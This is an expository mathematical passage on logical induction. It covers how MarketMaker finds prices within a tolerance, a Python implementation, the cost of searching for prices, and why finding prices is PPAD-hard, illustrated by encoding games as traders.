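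*Strong Approximations and Irrationality in Financial Networks with Financial Derivatives* (2021) defines a *weak* approximate fixed point as a point that the map moves only a little, and a *strong* one as a point close to an actual fixed point. For maps that aren't too steep, a sufficiently good strong approximation is also a weak one, but the trader above shows that a weak approximation need not be a strong one. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) makes the same point about approximate fixed points in general, and adds that finding a point near an actual fixed point is usually the harder problem.

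MarketMaker's condition is essentially the weak one. When the trader buys a sentence, the map raises its price by the smaller of two numbers, the number of shares and the distance from the price to 1. For a sale, the map lowers the price, and the second number is the distance to 0. The worst-case profit on the sentence is the product of the two numbers. On day 10 this product is at most 1/1024, so the smaller number is at most 1/32. For every sentence, then, either the trader trades at most 1/32 of a share or the price is within 1/32 of the end of the scale where the trade can't make money. Conversely, if the map moves a price by at most δ and the trader never trades more than B shares, where B is at least 1, the worst-case profit on that sentence is at most B·δ.

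The accepted prices may be far from a fixed point, but this doesn't matter for logical induction, because its criterion only concerns how much traders can win, and MarketMaker limits that directly.

### Why the tolerances must have a finite sum

The Fixed Point Lemma is about one day's strategy. IssaRice wondered at first whether a trader could still get rich by winning a lot on earlier days and nothing today. It can't, because MarketMaker has limited its profit on every one of those days too. By the end of day n, its total profit in any world is at most

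1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 2^-n = 1 − 2^-n,

which is less than 1. This holds in particular in the worlds that are consistent on day n, so the trader doesn't exploit the prices.

The bound also applies to a trader that buys a sentence cheaply and later sells it for more. Buying at 0.2 and selling at 0.8 earns 0.6 per share in every world, whether or not anyone ever proves the sentence. But buying t shares at 0.2 can earn up to 0.8·t, and on day 10 this maximum can't exceed 1/1024. The trader can therefore buy at most about 1/819 of a share at that price, which limits what it can make from selling later.

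The tolerances don't have to be powers of 2. Any positive tolerances with a finite sum will do, because the trader's total profit is at most that sum. They must be positive because of cases like 1/√2, where no rational price has a worst-case profit of zero. With a tolerance of 1/n² on day n, the sum is π²/6, so the trader can never win more than about 1.65. This schedule requires much less precision than the 2016 one. On day 10 the tolerance is 1/100 rather than 1/1024, and 7/10 becomes an acceptable price for the trader S(p) = 1/2 − p². On day 30 it is 1/900 rather than less than a billionth.

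A constant tolerance does not give the same protection. Suppose the tolerance is 1/100 every day, and a trader buys 1/100 of a share of "1+1=2" each day at any price. At a price of 0, the trader's largest possible profit on each purchase is exactly 1/100, so MarketMaker may accept 0 every day, and it will if its search tries 0 first. Once "1+1=2" is proved, the trader's holdings are worth n/100 on day n in every consistent world, so it exploits the prices. Under the 2016 schedule, MarketMaker could set the price at 0 only through day 6. The price would have to be at least about 0.22 on day 7, 0.90 on day 10 and 0.9999 on day 20.

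Shrinking the tolerances to zero isn't enough either. With a tolerance of 1/n on day n, a trader could buy 1/n of a share of "1+1=2" each day, and MarketMaker could again accept a price of 0 every time. The trader's total holdings would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit.

### Set-valued maps and Kakutani's theorem

The simple rule that sets a price to 1 if the trader buys and 0 if it sells can work if it returns a set of prices instead of a single price. If the trader buys φ, the set contains only 1, and if it sells φ, the set contains only 0. If it does neither, the set is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to such maps. It says that some point belongs to its own set of values, provided that each point has a nonempty convex set of values and the graph of the map contains all its limit points. For this rule, such a point is a list of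 prices at which the trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it is also a fixed point of the 2016 map.

*counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof*, an outline of a variant of logical induction, applies Kakutani's theorem to a map that takes each list of candidate prices to all the permitted price lists that are worst for the bets the trader makes at those candidate prices. Unlike the cut-off map, this map allows the permitted lists to form any suitable convex set instead of the whole cube. In the variant, for example, the prices of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1. The traders are still continuous, so prices close enough to the fixed point leave them only a tiny profit, and a brute-force search can find such prices.

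Traders' strategies can also be set-valued. A trader may then buy one share of a sentence below a price of 0.5 and sell one above it, if it accepts any trade between those two at exactly 0.5. By Kakutani's theorem, there are again prices, and a choice of trade at those prices, that leave the trader no profit in any world. For the sentence χ, "the price of χ today is below 0.5", the market maker sets a price of 0.5 and chooses a trade of zero shares. A set-valued strategy can jump from buying one share to selling one at a single price, which no continuous strategy can do, but the trader gives up control over what it does at that price.

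However, the argument for rational prices no longer works, because it relied on the profit being small near the fixed point. Suppose a trader buys one share if p² is below 1/2, sells one share if p² is above 1/2, and accepts any trade between those two if p² equals 1/2. The only safe price is again 1/√2. At 12/17, which was close enough for the continuous trader, this trader buys a whole share and can earn 5/17, or about 0.29. It can earn more than 0.29 at every other rational price too. MarketMaker's tolerance is 1/4 on day 2 and smaller on every later day, so its search would never end from day 2 on.

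## A Python implementation and the cost of exhaustive search

A computer can run the whole 2016 algorithm, at least for a few days and a few sentences. The programmer Alex Flint wrote Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, a package that follows the 2016 construction step by step and puts simplicity before efficiency. (The Monastic Academy is a Buddhist training centre that supported the work.)

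### The update function

The package does its work in one function, called "update", and each call stands for one day. The user passes in an observation, which is a sentence to treat as true from then on, and one new trader. The function then takes these steps:

1. Add the observation to the proved sentences and the new trader to the list of traders.
2. Get the day's trading strategy from every trader on the list.
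3. Scale each strategy down so that no trader can lose more than a fixed budget, and merge the results into one weighted sum. (Budgeter and TradingFirm do this in the 2016 algorithm.)
4. Search for prices at which the merged strategy's worst-case profit is within the tolerance.
5. Store these prices and return them.

The observations take the place of the deductive process. They don't have to be theorems, so a user can enter "the sky is blue or the sky is green".

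Step 4 uses MarketMaker's exhaustive search, which loops over every combination of truth values to find the worst-case profit. The tolerance is 1/2 on the first call and halves on each later call.

The program searches for prices for every sentence that some trader might buy or sell, and for every sentence whose price appears in some trader's formula. MarketMaker searches only over the sentences that might be traded and gives all others a price of 0, so Flint's search is larger whenever a trader's formula uses the price of a sentence that nobody trades.

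The 2016 algorithm generates traders by going through all possible programs. Most short programs do nothing sensible, so a test would take impractically long to reach an interesting trader. Flint therefore lets the user choose the traders and put the interesting ones first, but the prices are then protected only against the traders the user supplies.

### Pricing "Socrates is a man"

An example notebook runs the price search on its own, for the sentence "Socrates is a man" and a single trader. At price p, the trader buys

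min(1, max(−1, 8 − 10·p))

shares. It buys one share at any price up to 0.7 and sells one at any price from 0.9 upwards. In between, the number of shares falls steadily and reaches zero at 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search returns 4/5, where the trader doesn't trade at all.

Any price from about 0.7951 to 0.8012 would have met the tolerance, and 4/5 is the simplest fraction in that range. A search that tries 0 and 1 first, then tries fractions in order of increasing denominator, reaches it on the 11th attempt. If the trader only bought below 0.8 and never sold, every price from 0.8 to 1 would be safe, and the same search would return 1 on its second attempt.

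The notebook also calls the full update function three times. The first observation is "if Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal", yet the program prices that sentence at 0. This can happen because the 2016 algorithm multiplies the first trader's orders by at most 1/2 when it merges the traders, so a lone trader whose orders never exceed one share gets at most half a share on the first day. Half a share can't earn more than 1/2, the first day's tolerance, so every price is acceptable. After the second call the price is 1. The third call adds the observation that Socrates is a man, but the price of "Socrates is a man" stays at 0, which is acceptable as long as no trader buys that sentence.

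The prices in Monastic Academy's own example are also incoherent. After one update, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0. A trader could sell a share of the first sentence and buy a share of the second, which brings in 1 and loses nothing in any consistent world. After the second update, the two prices are swapped. These runs show that the algorithm works as specified, but they are far too short for the prices to become good probabilities.

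### Three exponential factors

Flint estimates that the running time is at least triply exponential in the number of sentences. He counts these sources of growth:

- **Candidate prices.** If the program tries 100 values for each price, it has 100 candidates for one sentence, 10,000 for two and a million for three. Separately, the number grows exponentially with the number of days, because the tolerance halves each day.
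- **Worlds.** For each candidate, the program computes the profit in every combination of truth values, and their number doubles with each sentence.
- **Formulas.** Scaling a trader down to its budget makes its formula longer, by a factor that also grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

The growth here is a product of three exponential factors. It is not "triply exponential" in the usual sense, which means a tower such as 2^(2^(2^m)) for m sentences. If each factor were 2^m, their product would be 8^m. For three sentences that is 512, while the tower is 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

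The program doesn't need the loop over worlds to check a price. The earlier profit formula, which picks the more profitable truth value for each sentence separately, gives the same result with only one term per sentence.

The budgets, by contrast, depend on logic. Garrabrant and colleagues multiply a trader's strategy by a factor computed from the trader's possible loss in each consistent world. If the trader has 2 left in some world and today's trade would lose 5 there, the factor is at most 2/5. The smallest factor over all consistent worlds applies to the whole trade.

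Choosing truth values separately would overstate the loss. Suppose a trader buys one share each of φ and its negation every day, at a price of 1/3 each. It gains 1/3 a day in every consistent world, but it would lose 2/3 a day in a world where both sentences were false. A budget that counted such worlds would soon stop the trader, even though its profit is riskless and its purchases should push the prices up.

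The formulas are long because the budget factor contains a copy of the trader's formulas for each consistent world. The factor has to be a formula itself because the day's prices are still unknown when the program computes it. A program can avoid the copying by waiting for a candidate list of prices, calculating the trades as numbers, and reusing those numbers for each world. It still has to find the consistent world with the tightest limit. Even deciding whether any world agrees with a given list of proved sentences is the satisfiability problem, and no known algorithm solves that quickly in every case.

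### How fine a grid has to be

The 2016 proof shows that the search ends but doesn't bound how long it takes. If the steepness and size of the trades are bounded, one can calculate a grid of prices that is certain to contain an acceptable point.

Suppose the strategy trades m sentences and never more than B shares of any of them. Suppose also that its slope is at most L, so that moving every price by at most δ changes each number of shares by at most L·δ. Take a fixed point and a candidate whose prices are all within δ of it. At the fixed point, the trader can't profit from any sentence. At the candidate, two things can have improved for it:

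- It may trade up to L·δ more shares of a sentence, and each share can earn at most 1.
- It may get a price that is better by up to δ on as many as B shares.

Its profit is therefore at most (L + B)·δ on each sentence, and at most

m·(L + B)·δ

in total.

For three sentences with L = B = 1, the bound is 6δ, so a tolerance of 2^-10 requires δ to be at most 1/6144. In a grid with step 1/3072, every point of the cube is within 1/6144 of a grid point in each coordinate, so some grid point meets the tolerance. The grid has 3073³ points, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁰. A tolerance of 1/100 needs only a step of 1/300, which gives about 2.7 × 10⁷ points.

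The tolerance schedule makes an enormous difference within a few weeks. The following table compares the times for 2^-n and the alternative 1/n², assuming a program that checks a million candidates per second.

| Day | Tolerance | Grid step | Grid points | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/10² | 1/300 | 2.7 × 10⁷ | 27 seconds |
| 10 | 2^-10 | 1/3072 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 8 hours |
| 20 | 1/20² | 1/1200 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 29 minutes |
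| 20 | 2^-20 | 1/3,145,728 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | about a million years |

Letting the tolerance shrink more slowly doesn't help much when the number of sentences grows. For ten sentences and a tolerance of 1/100, the step is 1/1000 and the grid has about 10³⁰ points.

A search can end well before these upper limits, as it did at 4/5, but it can also exceed them if it tries candidates in a wasteful order. There are about 2.9 million fractions between 0 and 1 with denominators up to 3072, but only 3073 of them are multiples of 1/3072. For three prices, searching all combinations of the fractions could take 2.4 × 10¹⁹ attempts, compared with 2.9 × 10¹⁰ for the multiples alone.

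A program needs L and B to use the grid, and it can compute upper bounds on both from the trader's formulas. Garrabrant and colleagues do this for B, working outwards from the smallest parts of a formula. For example, the bound for a product is the product of the bounds for its factors. Slopes can be bounded similarly, since the slope of a sum is at most the sum of the slopes, and the slope of a maximum is at most the larger of the two. The bounds can be very large, because a trader that has almost used up its budget may have to cut its trades sharply after a tiny change in price, which makes the merged strategy steep.

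### Following a path through the grid

Checking every grid point makes no use of the most useful information from a bad candidate, which is the direction its prices should move. Bisection uses that information when there is only one sentence to price. A lemma that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 allows something similar for several sentences.

Take two sentences with prices p and q, and cut the unit square into small triangles by drawing a grid and one diagonal in each cell. Give each grid point a colour according to what the price-adjustment map does there:

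- blue if the map lowers p,
- green if it lowers q but not p,
- red if it lowers neither.

The map can't raise a price that is already 1, so we count such a price as lowered. It also can't lower a price of 0. So the left edge of the square has no blue points, the top edge has no red ones, and the right edge is entirely blue. The bottom edge has only red and blue points, with red at the left corner and blue at the right.

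Sperner's lemma implies that some small triangle has corners of all three colours. The proof treats each side between a red corner and a blue corner as a door. A triangle with all three colours has one door, a triangle with only red and blue corners has two, and any other triangle has none. Only the bottom edge of the square has doors to the outside, and it has an odd number of them because one end is red and the other is blue. A walk that enters through one of these doors and keeps going through the next door can never return to a triangle, since that would require a third door. The walk therefore ends in a triangle with all three colours or leaves through another door in the bottom edge. Each walk that leaves uses two outside doors, and the number of outside doors is odd, so at least one walk must end in a triangle with all three colours.

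In a triangle whose corners have three different colours, each price has one corner where the map doesn't raise it and another where the map doesn't lower it. Because the corners are close together and the map is continuous, the map can move the prices only slightly at any corner. If L = B = 1, a grid step of 1/2048 keeps the worst-case profit to at most 1/1024.

Herbert Scarf turned this kind of argument into an algorithm in 1967, to compute equilibrium prices in economics. His method follows the path from door to door and evaluates the map only at the points it meets. With the trader that buys q − 1/2 shares of φ and 1/2 − p shares of ψ, the search for one price at a time circled the corners of the square forever. Scarf's path for this trader enters at the bottom left, runs up the left edge to a height of 1/2, and then turns right towards the centre, where both prices are 1/2. With a step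 of 1/2048, it passes through about 4,000 of the 8.4 million triangles.

The method works for any number of sentences, using one more colour than there are sentences and higher-dimensional versions of triangles. If the grid is fine enough, it always ends at prices that meet the tolerance, though they may not be near a fixed point. However, the length of the path can grow exponentially with the number of sentences, and there are strong reasons to believe that no method is fast for every strategy.

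For two sentences, the colours also allow true bisection. A program can cut the square in half and go around the edge of each half, counting changes from red to blue and subtracting changes from blue to red. If the result isn't zero, that half contains a triangle with all three colours. The program keeps such a half and cuts it again. With a step of 1/2048, it needs at most about 14,000 evaluations, compared with 4.2 million points in the full grid. For m sentences, it has to colour the surfaces of m-dimensional boxes. These surfaces have one dimension fewer than the full grid, but the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with m.

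### Going downhill

Local descent treats the worst-case profit as a landscape over the cube of prices and keeps moving to lower ground. It can work well where simple price adjustment fails. For the trader that caused the cycle, the worst-case profit turns out to be

(|p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2|)/2,

so the landscape is a single pit with its lowest point at the centre, and every way down leads there. If a program instead raised the price of whatever the trader bought and lowered the price of whatever it sold, in tiny steps, the prices would circle around the centre.

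In other landscapes, descent can get stuck. The earlier trader, for example, buys ((p − 0.2)² + 0.001)·(0.9 − p) shares of one sentence. A descent that starts at 0.7 reaches the fixed point at 0.9, but one that starts at 0.5 ends in a shallow dip near 0.201, where no small step lowers the profit. The price there is acceptable on day 10 but not on day 11.

So descent is not guaranteed to find acceptable prices, but the program can detect a failure by computing the worst-case profit of any candidate and comparing it with the tolerance. It could run a quick descent from several starting points and go back to the exhaustive search if they all fail. The prices would still satisfy the logical induction criterion, and only the running time would be uncertain.

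### The experiment proposed in 2016

Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a practical experiment that would use gradient descent to look for prices at which a collection of traders trade little. The experiment would cover a limited area of reasoning and use very fast traders, whose running time is constant or grows in proportion to the day number. They asked whether such a system, with enough insight and adjustment, would learn to respect logical patterns, but did not test this. They were hopeful because practical methods that combine many predictors often do well, even though the ideal methods they resemble can be uncomputable.

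Flint's package doesn't answer the question, since it uses exhaustive search and its examples run for only two or three updates. Experiments by Noarov and Roth show that a search for safe prices can be fast and accurate in machine learning, but they set one forecast at a time, which avoids searching in many dimensions. A test of the 2016 proposal would need many logically related sentences and enough days for traders to profit from the connections between them. Limiting the test to a small area of reasoning would at least keep the budgets manageable. With 12 prime sentences there are at most 4,096 combinations of truth values, and a program can list them all.

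## A game encoded as a trader: why finding the prices is hard

One can write a game as a trading strategy so that the prices at which the trader can't profit are the probabilities with which the players choose their moves in equilibrium. A program that quickly found such prices for every trading strategy could therefore also quickly find equilibria of games, and most computer scientists believe that no program can do that.

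### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match, and player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if they don't. The loser would always rather have shown the other side, so no pair of definite choices is stable. The players can also choose at random. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player has a probability for each possible move, and no player could raise their average winnings by changing only their own probabilities. The only equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2.

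John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium by applying Brouwer's theorem to a particular map, which Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, use throughout their analysis. For each move, the map computes how much the player would gain by always making that move, and it counts a loss as zero. It adds the gains to the probabilities, then divides by the new total so that they sum to 1 again. If player 1 shows heads with probability x, the new probability is

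(x + a)/(1 + a + b),

where a is the gain from always showing heads and b is the gain from always showing tails.

At an equilibrium no player can gain by switching moves, so the map changes nothing. Anywhere else, some player can gain from some move. That player must also be using a move that does no better than their current average, and the map lowers that move's probability. The fixed points are therefore exactly the equilibria.

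Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability x = 1/2 and player 2 with probability y = 3/4. Player 1 breaks even on average, but would win 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 per round by always showing heads. So a is 1/2, b is 0, and the map raises x to 1/(3/2) = 2/3. Player 2 can't gain by changing y, because player 1 shows heads half the time, so y stays the same.

### Turning a map into a trader

Any continuous map F from the cube of prices to itself can be turned into a trader. At prices V, the trader buys F(V) − V shares of each sentence, where a negative number means selling. MarketMaker's price-adjustment map adds the number of shares to the price, so for this trader it is F itself. The prices at which the trader can't make any profit are the fixed points of F.

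Prices that meet the tolerance are close to a fixed point of F. Suppose F raises a price from v to v + m. The trader buys m shares at v, and each can earn 1 − v, which is at least m because v + m is at most 1. The trader can therefore earn at least m². If F instead lowers the price by m, then v is at least m, and the trader can earn at least m² by selling m shares at v. The trader's largest possible profit is therefore at least the sum of the squares of all the price changes. If that profit is at most ε, F changes no price by more than √ε. On day 20, the tolerance is 2^-20, so F moves each accepted price by at most 2^-10, or about 0.001.

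To encode matching pennies, let x and y be the prices of two prime sentences φ and ψ. It doesn't matter what the sentences mean. The trader does the following at four pairs of prices:

| x | y | Shares of φ | Shares of ψ | Worst-case profit | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2/3 | 2/3 | never |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12 | through day 3 |
| 0.51 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.0098 | 0.0049 | through day 7 |
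| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | every day |

In the second row, the trader buys 1/6 of a share at a price of 1/2 and can earn 1/12. That is below the tolerance of 1/8 on day 3, but above the tolerance of 1/16 on day 4.

The earlier trader that buys q − 1/2 shares of φ and 1/2 − p shares of ψ encodes the same game more simply. In the search for one price at a time, the prices went around the corners of the square, just as strategies do when two players take turns switching to their best reply.

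Expressible features can represent Nash's map. The gains are sums and products of prices and payoffs, and a maximum sets losses to zero. The map divides by 1 plus the gains. This sum is at least 1, so the only division the map needs is the reciprocal of max(1, x).

### Games with more moves

In a larger game, each move gets its own sentence. A player's probabilities must sum to 1, but MarketMaker can choose any prices between 0 and 1. The trader can correct for this before it applies Nash's map. A formula that Etessami and Yannakakis use in a proof about market prices does the job. If a player has d moves and their prices sum to s, replace each price v by

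(v + max(0, 1 − s)/d)/max(1, s).

If the prices sum to less than 1, this step spreads the missing amount equally over the moves. If they sum to more than 1, it scales them all down. Prices that already sum to 1 don't change, so the fixed points of the combined map are still the equilibria of the game.

Prices that are only approximately correct also give an approximate equilibrium of the game. If both players have d moves and the prices meet a tolerance ε, Nash's map moves the corrected prices by at most (d + 1)·√ε. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that when this movement is small enough, the corrected prices form a δ-equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a chosen amount δ by changing their own probabilities. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a movement below δ²/(16d³) is enough. For ten moves per player and δ = 0.1, the tolerance of day 49 guarantees this. The required tolerance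 shrinks only as a fixed power of δ and of 1/d, which matters for the hardness result.

### PPAD

Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 to capture arguments like the one about the doors between triangles. A problem in PPAD describes a large network of positions, each with a short name. One fast program computes the position after any given one, and another computes the position before it. Each position has at most one successor and one predecessor, so the network consists of separate paths, loops and isolated positions. The problem supplies one position that has a successor but no predecessor, which is the start of a path. That path must end somewhere, and the task is to find any other position where a path starts or ends.

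Each step is quick, and so is checking a proposed answer. But if the names have 100 binary digits, there can be about 10³⁰ positions, and walking to the end of the path could take far too long. Nobody knows a method that reliably finds an answer without walking the path.

A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-hard. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard even if a δ-equilibrium is enough and the running time may grow polynomially with 1/δ as well as with the number of moves.

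Finding prices is therefore PPAD-hard too. Suppose a program could find acceptable prices for any strategy in time polynomial in the strategy's length and 1/ε. Then one could find a δ-equilibrium of any game in polynomial time by writing down the corresponding trader, running the program with a small enough tolerance, and reading the equilibrium off the prices. The looser schedule of tolerances, 1/n² on day n, greatly reduces the work when there are only a few sentences, but it doesn't remove this difficulty.

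This result applies to MarketMaker as a subroutine that must handle any strategy. In the 2016 algorithm, MarketMaker only receives the merged strategy, in which a trader that encodes a new game every day has a fixed, usually small weight. Other traders can buy and sell the same sentences and move the fixed point. So the result doesn't show that finding prices for the merged strategies is hard, or that every logical inductor has to solve games.

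### Forecasts that find equilibria

A similar result about forecasting is older. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Taken literally, this definition treats forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% as unrelated. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, give an example in which it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Both sets of forecasts are badly wrong, but when they are combined, it rains on 90 of the 300 days, which is exactly 30%.

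*Weak calibration* pools nearby forecasts in this way. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, consider forecasts that give a probability to each of d possible outcomes. They divide the space of forecasts into small cells and split each forecast's error among the corners of its cell, with closer corners getting more. Errors in opposite directions at the same corner cancel. The calibration rate is the total size of the errors left at the corners, divided by the number of rounds.

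Suppose a forecasting method achieved a rate of ε^c with cells of size ε, for every ε and some fixed c above 0. Hazan and Kakade prove that if its total running time were polynomial in d and 1/ε, every problem in PPAD would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof uses the forecaster to solve a two-player game with d moves per player:

1. The forecaster announces a probability for each of the d² pairs of moves.
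2. Each player works out a best reply to what the forecast implies about the other player, averaged over small random changes to that forecast.
3. The procedure draws a pair of moves from these two replies and gives it to the forecaster as the outcome.
4. After many rounds, the procedure picks one round at random, then picks a corner of that forecast's cell, favouring closer corners. It returns the players' averaged best replies to that corner.

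When the forecast is p, the average outcome matches the players' replies to p. A calibrated forecaster must match the average outcome, so its forecasts must usually be close to the players' replies. If each player's reply is close to what the other expected, the replies form an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain much by changing strategy.

The averaging in step 2 is necessary because a best reply can jump. In matching pennies, player 1's best reply switches from tails to heads as y passes 1/2. Without averaging, forecasts in the same cell could lead to opposite replies, and their errors could cancel even though none of them was near its own reply. Averaging over changes of up to δ makes the replies continuous and lowers average winnings by at most 2dδ. A larger δ makes the replies change more slowly but worsens them. Hazan and Kakade choose δ = ε^(1/3). With payoffs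 between 0 and 1 and small enough cells, the procedure succeeds with probability above 1/2. When it succeeds, no player can gain more than four times the calibration rate plus 22d·ε^(1/3).

These numbers are impractical even for small games. With ten moves per player, just getting the second term down to 0.1 requires an ε of about 10^-10. But the bound is polynomial, so the proof still works.

This problem doesn't arise when forecasting a single yes-or-no event, since bisection finds a safe forecast quickly. The difficulty comes from choosing many probabilities together.

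Foster and Hart extend the connection to fixed points in general. They prove that a deterministic forecaster can always achieve a smoothed form of calibration, even if whoever chooses the outcomes sees the forecasts first. Suppose that person always responds to a forecast c with the outcome g(c), where g is a fixed continuous function. Forecasts near c are then followed by outcomes near g(c), so a smoothly calibrated forecaster must mostly make forecasts c that are close to g(c). It therefore finds approximate fixed points of any continuous function. Foster and Hart argue that such forecasters must therefore be more complex, in general, than the usual methods for ordinary calibration, which use random forecasts and only have to find fixed points of linear maps.

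### Nearly fixed, but far from a fixed point

MarketMaker only has to find prices that the price-adjustment map barely moves, and these can be far from any fixed point. Etessami and Yannakakis compare such prices to a physical system that is only slightly out of balance but far from its resting position. They show that a point can be as far as possible from any fixed point even when the map moves it by an extremely small amount.

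A simple trader shows how this can happen. Squaring 1/2 ten times gives t = 2^-1024. Suppose the trader sells t shares of φ at every price. The only fixed point is a price of 0, since the map lowers any other price. But at a price of 1, the trader can earn at most 2^-1024, so MarketMaker may accept that price on every day through day 1,024. With 20 squarings, it could do so for more than a million days.

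Etessami and Yannakakis build the same repeated squaring into four-player games with only one equilibrium, in which a certain player never makes a certain move. If that player always makes the move, nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by changing their own probabilities. This amount shrinks doubly exponentially as the games get larger. In two-player games, however, a tolerance with polynomially many digits always guarantees that an approximate equilibrium is close to an exact one.

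Finding a point close to an actual fixed point may be much harder than any problem in PPAD. Etessami and Yannakakis consider three-player games with a single equilibrium, in which the probability of a certain move is either 0 or almost 1. They show that deciding which would also decide whether a sum of square roots, such as √d₁ + √d₂ + √d₃, is at most a given whole number. Since the 1970s, nobody has shown that this square-root problem is even in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The same difficulty arises in economics, where it can be hard to tell whether the only equilibrium price of a good is close to 0 or close to 1. MarketMaker avoids this difficulty because it only has to limit the trader's profit.

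### When finding prices lies in PPAD

For many strategies, finding acceptable prices is itself a problem in PPAD, and so no harder than finding equilibria of two-player games. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that finding a nearly fixed point lies in PPAD under two conditions:

- A program can compute the map at any rational point in polynomial time.
- To keep the change in the output below ε, it is enough to keep the change in the input below some δ that has only polynomially many digits.

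For prices, the second condition means that the strategy's steepness can be at most exponentially large. Trade sizes must have a similar bound. If the trader never buys or sells more than B shares of a sentence, where B is at least 1, its worst-case profit on that sentence is at most B times the distance the map moves the price. A tolerance of 2^-n is acceptable because it takes only about n binary digits to write down.

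The proof uses the coloured grid. Although the grid has exponentially many cells, each cell has a short name, from which a program can compute the colours of the cell's corners. The definition of PPAD also requires the program to compute which way the path runs. Scarf's method stores the door through which it entered, but a PPAD program is given only the current cell. With two sentences, the rule is to go through a door with its red corner on the left and its blue corner on the right. In a triangle with two doors, this makes one an entrance and the other an exit. For more sentences, Etessami and Yannakakis replace left and right with a comparison between the order of the colours and the order of the cell's edges.

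A strategy satisfies both conditions if its formulas are written out in full. The product of two numbers has about as many digits as the two numbers combined, so a formula of moderate length can't produce extremely long numbers from short ones. Nash's map has formulas of this kind.

Definitions make much shorter formulas possible. Garrabrant and colleagues write some of their traders as lists of equations in which each line can use the results of earlier lines. A trader written this way can start with 2 and square the previous result in each of the next 20 lines, which gives K = 2^1,048,576. Without definitions, the formula would contain more than a million 2s.

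Now let the trader buy K·(1/2 − p²) shares of a sentence at price p. As before, it stops trading only at 1/√2. For any fraction a/b, the difference between 1/2 and a²/b² is at least 1/(2b²), so at a price of a/b the trader can earn more than K/(7b²). The tolerance on day 1 is 1/2, and keeping the earnings below that requires a denominator b with more than 500,000 binary digits. Each further squaring of K roughly doubles the number of digits.

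When strategies can use definitions, finding prices for arbitrary strategies isn't in PPAD, because even writing down an acceptable price can take exponentially long. An efficient trader can cause this difficulty, since it has time to write n squarings on day n. Capping the trader's losses doesn't solve the problem, because a cap shrinks only large trades and this trade is already tiny at any acceptable price.

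### No computable deadline for learning

How hard it is to find prices depends on the strategies and the method used, but other limits apply to every computable logical inductor. For example, if the theory can describe computations, no computable rule gives, for each provable sentence, a day by which its price must be close to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by contradiction.

Suppose there were such a rule f. For any provable sentence φ and any margin ε, the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε). One could then decide whether any given sentence φ is provable by running two searches in parallel:

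- Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "provable".
- Look for a whole number b and a day n after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If one turns up, answer "not provable".

If φ is provable, the first search eventually succeeds, and the second can't succeed because f is correct. If φ is not provable, the first search never succeeds, but the second does. This is because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence approaches a limit below 1, so for some b the price is below 1 − 1/b on all sufficiently late days.

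So the two searches together would always give the right answer. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of such a theory, so f can't be computable.

The proof relies on the limiting price of an unprovable sentence φ being below 1. Suppose instead that the price approached 1. A trader could then sell one share of φ at 1/2 or more, another at 3/4 or more, another at 7/8 or more, and so on. If φ is true, the trader loses at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 in total. If φ is false, it keeps all the money from its sales, which grows without bound. Because φ is unprovable, there is always a consistent world in which φ is false, so the trader exploits the prices.

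No computable deadline would exist even if MarketMaker found each day's prices instantly, so this limit does not come from the difficulty of computing prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off between an inductor's running time and how quickly its prices converge, but they leave the exact relationship open.

### Why no logical inductor runs in polynomial time

Another limit follows from the definition of an efficient trader. If a logical inductor could compute its prices for day n in time polynomial in n, an efficient trader could run the inductor and learn each day's prices before betting.

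Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 1/2", and suppose the deductive process eventually outputs every theorem of a theory that can describe computations. On day n, the trader does the following:

1. It retraces its earlier decisions to find its last bet.
2. It runs the deductive process for n steps to see whether the output for any day up to n includes the sentence it bet on or that sentence's negation. If neither has appeared, it doesn't trade today.
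3. Otherwise, or if it has never made a bet, it runs the inductor to find today's price of χ_n. If the price is below 1/2, it buys one share of χ_n. If not, it sells one.

The trader is efficient because it can retrace its decisions in polynomial time. It repeats these steps for each earlier day, running the inductor at most n times and the deductive process for at most n steps per day.

Its strategies are also continuous, even though its decision jumps at 1/2, because the trader makes that decision before it writes down its strategy. The strategy is then either "buy one share" or "sell one share" at any price, which is a constant function. The earlier trader was not allowed because its strategy itself jumped when the candidate price crossed 1/2.

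The trader gains at least 1/2 on every bet. If the price is below 1/2, χ_n is true, and the trader buys a share worth 1 for less than 1/2. If the price is at least 1/2, χ_n is false, and the trader sells a worthless share for at least 1/2.

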